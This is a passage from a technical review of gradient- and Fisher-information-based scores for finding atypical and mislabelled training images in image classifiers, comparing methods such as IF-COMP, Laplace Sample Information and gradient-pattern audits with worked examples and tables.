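To avoid retraining, Harutyunyan and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting parameters, which gives an exact formula for the effect of removing an image. They checked this against retraining on 1,000 images. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the estimated changes in predictions for cats and dogs correlated with the true changes at 0.88, or 0.93 with weight decay. For a small convolutional network trained on digits from scratch, the correlation was only 0.03 without weight decay and 0.07 with it. The measure is therefore reliable mainly for pretrained or very wide networks.

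Among images of cats and dogs, and among handwritten 4s and 9s, those with the lowest unique-information scores looked typical and easy, while those with the highest looked atypical and harder. Among photographs of diseased cassava plants, the top images were close-ups of the diseased spots, so an unusually clear picture can also score high. Images from rare classes scored higher on average.

Harutyunyan and colleagues' best experiment for separating atypical images from mislabelled ones used CIFAR-10. They made a class called "pets" from 4,000 dogs and 200 cats and trained a network to distinguish it from 4,000 deer. Every cat had the correct label but was unlike most of its class. The cats had more unique information on average, as one would hope. I would like to see the same experiment with a plain Fisher trace, since the experiment doesn't require retraining or influence functions.

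*Laplace Sample Information* compares the parameters instead of the predictions. As mentioned earlier, it fits a Gaussian to the parameters with and without image i. The covariance Σ is the inverse Hessian of the total loss, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians is

½ [ (θ₋ᵢ − θ)ᵀ Σ₋ᵢ⁻¹ (θ₋ᵢ − θ) + tr(Σ₋ᵢ⁻¹Σ) − P + ln(det Σ₋ᵢ / det Σ) ]

where P is the number of parameters. The first term measures how far the parameters move, and the others measure how the curvature changes. When removing the image changes the curvature only slightly, the first-order effects in the other terms cancel. By the same estimate as before, what remains is about half the self-influence. The link to Fisher information is through the Hessian, which one can approximate with the average Fisher matrix.

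This method leaves out each image in turn and retrains only a small classifier on top of a fixed ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On 400 CIFAR-10 images, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from retraining a small convolutional network in full.

Most images scored low and a few scored very high. Among CIFAR-10 birds and aeroplanes, pictures with a blue sky scored lowest, while aeroplanes in front of the sun and frontal views of ostriches scored highest. In a set of children's chest X-rays, one high-scoring image turned out to show an adult woman, so it did not belong in the dataset.

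Reusing a fixed network can miss memorised images if the network was trained on them. Feldman and Zhang tried a similar shortcut on CIFAR-100, taking feature vectors from a network trained on the whole dataset and retraining only the final layer on subsets. This found 38 images with a memorisation estimate above 0.25, whereas retraining whole networks had found 18,099, because the feature vectors already reflected the memorised images. *Laplace Sample Information* avoids this problem for CIFAR-10, because its ImageNet network had not learned from CIFAR-10 labels. But two of its other test sets are subsets of ImageNet, so their feature vectors may already reflect the labels of the images being scored.

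The algebra above implies that unique information and Laplace Sample Information should rank images in nearly the same order, since both are approximately proportional to self-influence. But *Laplace Sample Information* reports only a weak correlation between the two scores on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It attributes this to the linear approximation, and the different loss functions may also contribute. The highest- and lowest-ranked images look convincing in both papers, so inspecting them is evidently not enough to determine which ranking to trust.

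### Four hard cases

**A heavily noisy image.** Martin and Elster gradually added noise to a photograph of a street. At first all their measures rose, and the Fisher form was well above the rest around the point where the network began to misclassify the picture. With still more noise, the network's highest class probability became almost exactly 1 and all the measures fell towards zero, so the most damaged pictures were scored as the most ordinary.

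The last-layer formula shows how this can happen. With two classes, no offsets, a logit difference of 2 and a feature vector with |h|² = 10, the expected last-layer score is 2.10. If the noise enlarges every feature by the same factor, the logit difference grows by that factor too.

| Features multiplied by | Squared length of h | Probability of predicted class | Expected last-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
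| 1 | 10 | 0.881 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.982 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.9997 | 0.11 |

The squared length grows quadratically, but the uncertainty shrinks exponentially, which soon outweighs that growth. If the noisy picture were in the training set with the label "street" and the network confidently predicted "forest", the *empirical* trace would stay very large until the network learned the label.

**When the network classifies a rare image confidently**, the expected trace is likely to be low, because the prediction is confident and the trace does not measure rarity. Such images may include the cats among the dogs, since few cats look like deer. Leverage does measure rarity, as in the earlier two-feature example, and it does so at any level of confidence as long as damping is negligible.

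**Common images can be ambiguous.** When Martin and Elster morphed a handwritten 4 into a 9, every measure peaked in between, where the digit could be either. Ambiguity can also be normal for a class. In the X-ray dataset, even experts find it hard to distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia, so a typical X-ray may get a near-even prediction and therefore a high expected trace. A few hundred such X-rays could fill the top of a trace ranking, though none of them is atypical. Their leverage would be low because they share the same features. For example, if 500 images shared one feature that no other image had, each would have a leverage of 0.002.

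CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. Suppose a network can classify an atypical image only if it has trained on that image or its near-duplicate. Leave-one-out memorisation is then zero for both, because removing one leaves the other in the training set. Feldman and Zhang train on 70% subsets, so a network trained without one image would still have the other about 70% of the time, and their memorisation estimate would be about 0.3. With three copies in total, it would be about 0.09.

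Unique information has the same limitation, so Harutyunyan and colleagues got better results when they removed images in small batches and recomputed the scores after each batch. A Fisher trace ignores duplicates, which is an advantage for finding atypical images, because a strange image is still unlike the rest of its class when there are two copies of it.

### When outliers are the wrong answer

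A ranking that reliably found outliers could still be unhelpful. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *DIVINE* that methods for finding influential training data tend to favour outliers, which limits what people can learn about how a model treats typical data. They propose choosing a *set* of images that is both influential and diverse, to better represent the training data.

Schioppa and colleagues found that the most helpful training images for a photograph of strawberries included many complicated scenes with other objects or oddly shaped fruit. When they scaled all the gradients to the same length, the top images became less unusual. The empirical Fisher trace measures gradient length, so a ranking by the trace should be especially prone to favoring unusual images.

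The objection matters most when the scores are used to explain a model's general behaviour or to choose a small training set. On handwritten 4s and 9s, Harutyunyan and colleagues removed many of the least informative images with little effect on accuracy. But once they had removed more than 80%, the remaining high-scoring images made a worse training set than the same number of low-scoring images. *Laplace Sample Information* divided CIFAR-10 into thirds by score, and a small classifier trained on the middle third had the best test accuracy.

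Ranking outliers highly is much less of a problem for someone checking a dataset by hand. The X-ray of the adult woman is a poor illustration of childhood pneumonia, but someone cleaning the dataset would want to see images like it first.

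## Do high scores find mislabelled images?

How well a score finds mislabelled images depends heavily on which trace it uses. The expected trace ignores the recorded label, so it can only pick up a labelling error indirectly. In the earlier four-image example, it could not separate a clean image from a mislabelled one with the same confident prediction. The empirical trace uses the recorded label and could separate them, but only until the network fitted the wrong label.

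### Wrong labels against hard clean images

Early in training, mislabelled images tend to have high losses, but so do hard images with correct labels. Peng and colleagues tested whether the empirical trace can distinguish the two. They trained a network briefly on data with some wrong labels, then kept all the mislabelled images and the 20% of correctly labelled images with the highest loss. On this set, the last-layer empirical trace had an AUROC of 0.823 for finding the wrong labels. The loss had an AUROC of 0.503, and the network's confidence and entropy were also close to chance.

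The trace clearly beats the loss on this set, but the set favours any score other than the loss, because choosing clean images for their high loss removes the difference that the loss would otherwise detect. Suppose two scores are independent among clean images and among mislabelled ones, and mislabelled images average 1.4 standard deviations higher than clean ones on each. If both scores are normally distributed within each group, each has an AUROC of 0.84 on the whole dataset. If we then keep only the fifth of the clean images that score highest on the first, its AUROC falls to 0.51, while that of the second stays at 0.84. These values are very close to the published ones, although the two scores are equally good.

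The loss and the last-layer trace are closely related because the loss nearly determines |p − e_y|. Once the losses match, the trace can separate the groups only through the length of the feature vector or the way the network spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. A difference in that spread would also affect the entropy, which was close to chance, so the length of the feature vector is the most likely source of most of the 0.823. Ordinary pictures may produce longer feature vectors than odd ones. Peng and colleagues do not report the length of the feature vector on its own, or the dataset and noise rate for this test.

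The test shows that the trace contains some information the loss does not, but not that the trace is better at finding wrong labels in a whole dataset. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* made that comparison in 22 combinations of network and noisy labels, for networks that had already fitted nearly all their labels. The mean AUROC was 0.838 for the loss and 0.830 for the gradient norm, which ranks images exactly as the empirical trace for the same layers does. The gradient norm never beat the loss by more than 0.006.

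### Adding the direction of the gradient

The trace measures only the gradient's length, so it also cannot show whether a large gradient would improve the network or damage it. Peng and colleagues therefore propose relative geometric conflict, which compares the gradient's direction with that of a gradient from a second network, the teacher. The teacher is a slowly moving average of the network in training. After each step, its parameters are 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the current network's.

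If t is the teacher's list of class probabilities (slightly sharpened), the two last-layer gradients are (p − e_y)hᵀ for the recorded label and (p − t)hᵀ for the teacher's prediction. The conflict is

C = 1 − cos(angle between the two gradients)

C is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Both gradients contain the same feature vector h, which cancels, so C depends only on the angle between p − e_y and p − t.

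For example, suppose the network gives probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for an image with recorded label 1. If the teacher gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), both gradients would raise the probability of class 1, and the conflict is 0.01. If the teacher gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the conflict is 1.99. The loss and the empirical trace are the same in both cases. Ideally, a hard but correctly labelled image would show the first pattern, and a mislabelled image would show the second.

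The full method standardises the conflict and the log ratio of the two traces, then gives them weights of 80% and 20%. During training, the classifier learns less from the recorded label and more from the teacher's prediction when an image has a high combined score. The feature vector also cancels from the ratio, apart from the effect of a tiny constant, so the full method drops the quantity that probably produced most of the trace's advantage in the matched-loss test.

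The table shows test accuracy in per cent. Uniform noise replaces a label with a random one, and asymmetric noise changes labels from one class to another specific class. IDO is the earlier method this one builds on.

| Labels | IDO | Trace alone | Trace and teacher | With conflict added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 90.4 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 86.9 | 88.4 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
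| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 80.7 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 84.3 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 70.8 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 63.2 | 64.4 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |

The full method was also about four points ahead of IDO on two datasets with naturally occurring errors, reaching 81.4% on Animal-10N (photographs of easily confused animals) and 78.5% on Food-101N (food photographs with labels from the web). All of these results come from the researchers' own 30-epoch training protocol. Adding the conflict improved the result in every row by 0.2 to 1.8 points. However, the teacher's loss on the recorded label would also separate the two cases in the example, and the published ablation doesn't include that simpler score.

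The method depends on the teacher being right. If the teacher in the example has learned the wrong label, it gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the mislabelled image too, and the conflict is again 0.01. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that heavy uniform noise can bias the teacher towards the wrong labels, and that heavy asymmetric noise can make the wrong gradients partly consistent with the teacher.

A shortage of data causes a similar problem. With the full training set, the method wrongly flagged 16% of the hard clean images, compared with 22% for the trace alone. With only a fifth of the data, the method wrongly flagged 49%, compared with 46% for the trace alone. The trace alone also gave slightly better test accuracy in that case, 84.7% against 84.3%.

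### Why random errors are the easy case

Researchers often create wrong labels at random so that they know exactly which ones are wrong. Random errors are easier to find than most real ones because a random wrong label usually names something that looks nothing like the picture, and because the errors don't form a consistent pattern.

Suppose 20% of the cat images in a ten-class dataset are given a random wrong label, so that each wrong class accounts for about 2.2% of them. A network that has learned these proportions but has not memorised individual images has a loss of 0.22 on the correct labels and 3.81 on the wrong ones. If all the wrong labels are "dog" instead, the network learns to give "dog" a probability of 20% for these images, and the loss on the wrong labels falls to 1.61. If a particular kind of cat is always labelled "dog", the network can learn this as a rule, and the wrong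 labels need not have a higher loss than the correct ones at any point in training.

After the network has fitted its labels, the gradient norm still detects random label errors better than annotators' real mistakes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, its AUROC was 0.913 when 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random, and 0.837 with real annotators' labels, about 17% of which were wrong.

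Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, tested self-influence on the easy case of random label errors. They changed 10% of the training labels, retrained the network, ranked the images by self-influence and counted how many of the changed labels someone would find by inspecting the top 10% to 50%. They concluded that self-influence can find wrong labels automatically. They also argued that it has a better theoretical basis than the loss, but did not compare the two scores' detection rates.

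In the original MNIST dataset, 16 of the 20 images with the highest self-influence were judged to be mislabelled or ambiguous. The list is useful for checking the data, but an ambiguous digit can have the right label, and the count doesn't cover errors further down the ranking.

George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test, on text and tables instead of images, in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. On 19 datasets, they compared detectors including self-influence and TracIn, which sums squared gradient lengths over training. In some tests, 30% of the examples received a random label, and in others the labels came from imperfect automatic rules, such as a rule for labelling messages as spam.

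Removing suspicious examples before training worked less well when the errors followed rules than when they were random. Success on random errors also did not predict success on rule-based ones. A detector's result on random noise is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on real annotation errors, at least for this kind of data.

No detector was clearly the best, but AGRA was the most consistent when people relabelled the suspicious examples. AGRA compares the direction of an example's gradient with the average gradient of other examples, so this result gives some independent support for using the gradient's direction as well as its size.

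In two small illustrations with images, George and colleagues also applied TracIn to a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network and looked at the most suspicious picture in each class. On CIFAR-10, these included a windsurfer labelled "ship" and a close-up of the front of a truck. On Animal-10N, they included drawings of a cheetah and a wolf, and a coyote sitting in a bus. Many of these are atypical images whose labels are defensible or plainly right. Flagging such images is the main problem with using gradient size to find errors.

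### IF-COMP and its baselines

*Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of gradient-based scores across kinds of noise. Its own score, IF-COMP, is based on a hypothetical procedure in which we add an image to the training set with each possible label in turn and refit the network each time. If the network can fit any label easily, the rest of the data provides little evidence about which label is right.

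Refitting without restrictions is useless for this, because large networks can memorise anything. When Ng and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 with 60 extra images under all ten labels, one combination at a time, it gave nearly every added label a probability close to 1. They therefore penalise changes to the parameters and to the existing predictions, as in the proximal response of Bae and colleagues, and estimate the result with influence functions. The score is

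IF-COMP = loss + (1/n) Σ_y p(y) g(y)ᵀF⁻¹g(y)

The second term, tr(F⁻¹F_i)/n, is the leverage derived earlier and doesn't use the recorded label. Before computing it, Ng and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature (1,000 for CIFAR-10). This makes the predicted class probabilities almost equal, so the term no longer shrinks when the network becomes confident. The term then mainly measures how easily the parameters can change this image's logits without disturbing the other predictions.

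Their analysis of annotators' errors on CIFAR-10 shows why both terms are useful. Early in training, wrong labels have a high loss. Later the network memorises them, so their loss falls, and the second term rises. At the usual temperature of 1, the second term followed the loss and added nothing. These results qualify the earlier point about the expected trace. A label-free Fisher score can find wrong labels that the network has memorised, but this one needed the inverse matrix and a very high temperature, neither of which the plain expected trace uses.

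The table gives the AUROC for finding mislabelled images. In data-dependent noise, the chance that a label is wrong depends on the image. Asymmetric noise changes labels to a fixed, similar class.

| Score | CIFAR-10: annotators | Data-dependent | 30% asymmetric | 60% uniform | CIFAR-100: 30% asymmetric | 60% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.905 | 0.491 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.583 | 0.580 |
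| EL2N | 0.734 | 0.522 | 0.515 | 0.516 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| GraNd | 0.705 | 0.513 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.523 | 0.502 |
| Self-influence | 0.954 | 0.558 | 0.873 | 0.432 | 0.722 | 0.584 |
| IF-COMP | 0.969 | 0.881 | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.794 | 0.952 |

On CIFAR-10 with data-dependent noise, all four baselines performed close to chance at finding mislabelled images, and only IF-COMP was very useful. GraNd, the tested score most similar to the empirical Fisher trace, was useful only for finding annotators' errors.

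The results for 60% uniform noise are harder to explain. Even at this rate, 40% of cats have the label "cat" and under 7% have any given wrong label, so a network that hasn't memorised the labels should have clearly higher losses on mislabelled images. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, the loss after two epochs had an AUROC of 0.992 at the same nominal noise rate. That study started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may account for part of the difference. In the comparison above, EL2N and GraNd were computed at epoch 20, by which time the network may also have begun to memorise the labels.

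On CIFAR-100, the table leaves out annotators' errors and data-dependent noise because all five scores, including IF-COMP, had AUROCs between about 0.495 and 0.505. With 50,000 images and 40% wrong labels, a score unrelated to the errors would fall in that range about 95% of the time. Even difficult noise would normally be at least weakly detectable, and the loss in the pretrained networks had an AUROC of 0.932 on annotators' errors for CIFAR-100 after two epochs. A list of wrong labels in a different order from the images would produce results like these, although nothing in the paper confirms such a mistake. These results are therefore not good evidence that real errors on CIFAR-100 are undetectable.

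### Comparing gradient patterns

By the end of training, the network has usually fitted the wrong labels, and often the finished network is all that is available. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, from November 2026, addresses this case. It starts by separating the size of the gradient from its pattern:

g(y) = −(1 − p_y) ∇φ, where φ = z_y − Σ_{c≠y} r_c z_c

Here r_c is class c's share of the probability outside class y, and the derivative treats these shares as constants. The empirical trace is therefore (1 − p_y)² |∇φ|². As the classifier fits the label, (1 − p_y)² approaches zero, but ∇φ need not shrink too.

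The method takes the absolute value of each entry of g and divides by the sum of these values. The factor 1 − p_y cancels, and the result records which weights the image would change most, whatever the size of the change. The audit then has four steps:

1. Compute the pattern of every image under its recorded label, and average the patterns for each label.
2. For each image, find the cosine similarity to the average for its own label (leaving the image itself out) and to the closest other average. The first minus the second is the margin.
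3. Recompute the pattern and the margin with the closest other class as the label.
4. Flag the image if the new label has the larger margin, and propose that label as the correction.

The gradient of a layer combines the activations entering it with the errors coming back from the output. A cat labelled "dog" has the activations of a cat and the errors of a dog label. In the simplest case, where the layer acts at one position, the similarity of two gradients is the product of their similarities on these two parts. If cats and dogs have a similarity of 0.5 on each part, the mislabelled cat has a similarity of 0.5 to both classes, whereas a typical cat has a similarity of 1 to its own class and 0.25 to dogs. Relabelling the image as "cat" makes both parts match those of other cats.

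The experiments used networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for 40 epochs on the noisy labels, by which point they had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. The table gives AUROCs for one of these networks, ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

| Labels | Loss | Gradient norm | Self-influence (no inverse matrix) | TracIn, five checkpoints | Gradient pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, annotators, 9% wrong | 0.880 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.987 | 0.958 |
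| CIFAR-10, annotators, 17% wrong | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10, annotators, 40% wrong | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 0.757 | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.842 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100, annotators, 40% wrong | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.912 |

So the pattern adds a great deal of information beyond gradient size once the network has fitted its labels. The normalisation is essential, since using unnormalised magnitudes in the same comparison lowered the AUROC on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels from 0.965 to 0.784. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of an individual gradient, so the normalisation probably helps by stopping a few images with large gradients from dominating the class averages.

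The audit uses weights from the last four blocks of the network. With the final classification layer alone, the mean AUROC after fitting fell to 0.654, so the compute-saving last-layer shortcut does not carry over to this method.

People who saved an early checkpoint have less need for the pattern from the finished network. The ordinary loss after two epochs had an AUROC of at least 0.980 in all the CIFAR-10 rows of the table, and it did better than the pattern in most of them.

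The pattern method also compares well with confident learning, an established approach that trains extra networks and checks each label against predictions from networks that didn't train on it. Over 11 noisy settings, confident learning had a mean AUROC of 0.969 and the pattern method 0.958. But confident learning needed four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes on CIFAR, while the pattern method took 14 seconds. When 40% of the labels in the affected CIFAR-10 classes were moved to a fixed similar class, the pattern method had the higher AUROC, 0.992 to 0.919.

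### Counting and removing the wrong labels

The share of flagged images also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong:

estimated error rate = true error rate × (detection rate / precision)

where precision is the share of flagged images that really are mislabelled. If the flags are precise but incomplete, the estimate is too low. For the CIFAR-10 labels with 39.4% errors, the finished ViT-S gave an estimate of 28.9%. Across the noisy CIFAR-10 settings, this network's estimates were 54–96% of the true rate, and on clean training sets the method flagged at most 1% of the images. It is best to treat the estimate as a lower bound.

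This method, too, finds random label errors more easily than confusions between similar classes, which make up most of the errors it misses. On CIFAR-100, it found 54% of annotators' errors that crossed between broad groups of classes but only 28% of those within a group, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. In a test with 1,000 species, it caught 97% of the errors when the wrong label was a random species but only 49% when the label was a similar species.

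Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. For the ViT-S network, mean accuracy was 90.2% with the pattern method and 85.8% when the same number of images with the highest loss were removed instead.

### Auditing a dataset with 2% wrong labels

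Most of these tests used far more errors than a carefully labelled dataset would contain, and false alarms matter much more when errors are rare. In the matched-loss test, about half of the images appear to have been mislabelled. The area under the precision–recall curve for the loss was 0.501, and an uninformative score would have an area equal to the share of mislabelled images.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, of which 1,000 (2%) are mislabelled. A score with a loose cut-off flags 70% of the mislabelled images and 5% of the correctly labelled ones. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94, which is better than most of the gradient-size results above.

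The strict cut-off in the table uses rates from one of the hardest tests of the pattern method. In that test, each CIFAR-10 image had a label from one randomly chosen annotator, and about 5.2% of the labels were wrong. The method found 24% of the wrong labels with a precision of 89%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.16%.

| | Loose cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 70% of 1,000 = 700 | 24% of 1,000 = 240 |
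| Right labels flagged | 5% of 49,000 = 2,450 | 0.16% of 49,000 = 78 |
| Total flagged | 3,150 | 318 |
| Share of flagged images that are mislabelled | 22% | 75% |

With the loose cut-off, nearly four in five flagged images have the right label. The ranking is still useful for manual checking, since 3,150 images chosen at random would contain only about 63 errors. The strict cut-off takes a tenth of the work but leaves 760 wrong labels in the data.

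Choosing between cut-offs requires some labels that are known to be correct. When George and colleagues chose the cut-off using validation data with the same errors as the training data, the best setting was often to remove nothing, and filtering gave no improvement over training on all the data. They also found that detectors tended to remove too many examples from rare classes.

False alarms will probably be more common among hard clean images than easy ones. If the score flags 22% of the hardest fifth of clean images, the rate that Peng and colleagues report for the trace alone, and 0.75% of the rest, the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but about 2,160 of the 2,450 false alarms are hard clean images. Deleting everything above the loose cut-off would remove about three hard clean images for every wrong label removed.

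## How the training stage and the layer change the ranking

Once a network has fitted an image's wrong label, both last-layer traces for that image can equal those of a clean image, as in the earlier four-image example. Before that point in training, the two images' traces can differ widely. A Fisher ranking therefore applies only to the checkpoint at which it was computed, and often only to one layer.

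### From shared patterns to exceptions

Networks usually learn the patterns that many images share before they memorise exceptions. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels at random. The network first predicted the true class for many mislabelled images, and only later predicted their incorrect labels.

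A linear classifier also provably learns from correctly labelled images before it memorises mislabelled ones. At the start of training, the prediction error p − e_y (the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label) is about equally large for every image, so the average gradient follows the correctly labelled majority. The errors then shrink for correctly labelled images and grow for mislabelled ones, until the mislabelled images dominate the gradient and the classifier memorises them.

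Agreement between gradients matters as much as their size. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) points out that gradients add up more when they point in the same direction. If 1,000 images all have gradients of length c, they have the same empirical trace. But 900 aligned gradients have a sum of length 900c, while 100 gradients at right angles to each other have a sum of length only 10c. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), the gradients of correctly labelled images agreed with each other more than those of mislabelled images did, which would explain why networks learn the correct labels first.

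The table compares two images of class 1 as training progresses, one of them mislabeled as class 2. It uses the last-layer formulas with three classes, |h|² = 10 and invented probabilities.

| Point in training | Wrong label: probabilities | Expected | Empirical | Right label: probabilities | Expected | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 6.67 | 6.67 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 6.67 | 6.67 |
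| Shared pattern learned | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.85 | 17.2 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Wrong label half learned | (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) | 5.38 | 5.02 | (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Both labels fitted | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.39 | 0.006 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.39 | 0.006 |

The empirical trace separates the two images best after the network has learned the shared pattern and before it starts to memorise. The expected trace can't separate them at that point, because it ignores the recorded label. It separates them later, when the prediction for the mislabelled image passes through a near-tie as it moves from the true class to the recorded one. An expected-trace ranking could therefore find wrong labels during memorisation, but only those that the network is learning at that checkpoint.

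Both traces shrink at the end of training because a confident, fitted prediction leaves little error and little uncertainty. If q is the probability outside the recorded class, the factor 1 − Σ_c p_c² in the expected score is about 2q when q is small, while the factor |p − e_y|² in the empirical score is at most 2q². Reducing q from 0.02 to 0.002 therefore reduces the expected score about tenfold and the empirical score about a hundredfold. The ranking can change because the scores of different images shrink by different factors. After fitting, it depends on small differences in confidence and on the lengths of the feature vectors, which may be unrelated to how hard an image was to learn.

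### Scores and influence at different checkpoints

The table keeps the feature vector fixed, but the vector changes during real training. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tracked the expected trace averaged over the training data. It rose quickly at first, then fell as test accuracy levelled off. Predictions are least certain at the start, so the early rise must come mostly from logits becoming more sensitive to the parameters. Blurring the training images for the first part of training left the average trace much higher, even after the blur was removed, which they attribute to the network having to memorise labels case by case.

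*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) links the trace to memorisation more directly. Penalising the trace in the training loss slowed the learning of wrong labels more than that of correct ones. But both results concern an average over many images, so they don't show that the images with the highest traces are the memorised ones.

Related scores for single images also change during training. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) scores each image by multiplying its prediction error by the variance of its prediction. For the ImageNet class "great white shark", the lowest-scoring images were already typical sharks at epoch 50, but unusual images kept appearing among the high scores, including one at epoch 100 that showed a woman's face more prominently than the shark. The pixel-gradient score VoG, whose relation to error reverses during training, also reflected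 colour in the first epochs, when Agarwal and colleagues found that the lowest-ranked apples were disproportionately red.

The influence that a score might measure can also change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small linear network to predict the features of animals and plants, then retrained it without the dog and compared the losses throughout training. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, including the dog helped it learn the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, including the dog increased the loss on the sparrow.

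In another test, they left out an example for only a short period of training. The effect was largest when this period fell at the stage where their estimate of the example's influence peaked. The network is a toy, but the result is a problem for any check of a Fisher score against influence that doesn't specify when each was measured.

### Equal traces, different directions

Choosing a better checkpoint cannot recover information that the trace never contained. Consider a network with two parameters and ten training images. Nine images have the per-image Fisher matrix

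[1 0; 0 0]

and the tenth has

[0 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates rows. Every image has a trace of 1. But the first nine all affect the same parameter, and the tenth is alone in affecting the other. The dataset's matrix is the average of the ten:

[0.9 0; 0 0.1]

In the average Fisher matrix F, the direction that nine images share has an eigenvalue of 0.9, and the tenth image's direction has an eigenvalue of 0.1. Averaging over n images divides the curvature along a direction by n when only one image contributes to it, however large that image's curvature is. The leverage tr(F⁻¹F_i)/n is 0.11 for each of the nine images and 1 for the tenth, so it does distinguish the tenth from the rest.

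Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use this idea to explain why memorisation seemed to occupy the flat directions of the dataset's matrix, even though earlier work had found that the loss is sharply curved around memorised examples. Both can be true if each memorised example has its own sharp direction.

A trace cannot show whether an image acts along a direction it shares with other images or one of its own. Two 2026 studies examined this directly, one with the recorded labels and the other with labels drawn from the model.

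### Fisher Rank Inflation

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measure how many directions the training gradients occupy. They compute the last-layer gradient g_i of each image under its recorded label, subtract the average gradient, and add up the outer products of the results to form a matrix S. If λ_k are the positive eigenvalues of S, each has a share s_k = λ_k / Σ_j λ_j of the total. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

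er(S) = exp(−Σ_k s_k log s_k)

Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is only 1.18. An image's leave-one-out contribution is

Δ_i = er(S) − er(S₋ᵢ)

where S₋ᵢ is the same matrix without image i. A positive value means that removing the image lowers the effective rank. "Leave-one-out" refers only to this matrix. The network stays the same, so Δ_i does not measure leave-one-out influence.

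In the ten-image example, suppose the gradients have length 1 and lie along the same two directions, and ignore the subtraction of the average. The eigenvalues of S are then 9 and 1, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.384. Removing the tenth image leaves one direction and an effective rank of 1, so its contribution is 0.384. Removing one of the other nine leaves eigenvalues of 8 and 1 and raises the effective rank to 1.417, so that image's contribution is −0.033.

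In general, increasing an eigenvalue raises the effective rank only if that eigenvalue's share of the total is below 1/er(S). A cat image with the wrong label combines the features of a cat with the prediction error of a different label. This combination is rare among correctly labelled images, so the image's gradient often lies partly in directions where the clean gradients are weak or absent. Removing the image reduces the small eigenvalues in those directions and concentrates the remaining spectrum.

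For a small change, the contribution is approximately

Δ_i ≈ (n/(n−1)) Σ_k β_k (u_k · ḡ_i)²

where n is the number of images, ḡ_i is the gradient minus the average and u_k is the k-th eigenvector. The weight β_k is positive for weak directions and negative for strong ones. If every weight were 1, the sum would be the empirical trace of the centred gradient. Rank contribution therefore uses the same squared components as the trace, but counts strong directions against an image.

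Bathula and Joshi trained networks on 20,000 images and computed the effective rank every five epochs. The rank rose while the networks were memorising wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. The peak was higher with more wrong labels. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it averaged 28.9 with clean labels, 62.7 with 20% wrong and 97.1 with 60% wrong. Bathula and Joshi then computed the contributions of 2,048 images at the peak of each run. The table gives averages over five runs.

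| Network and data | All wrong labels | Wrong labels in top 100 | AUROC | Peak epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | about 50% | 96.2% | 0.683 | 66 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | about 50% | 95.0% | 0.681 | 52 |
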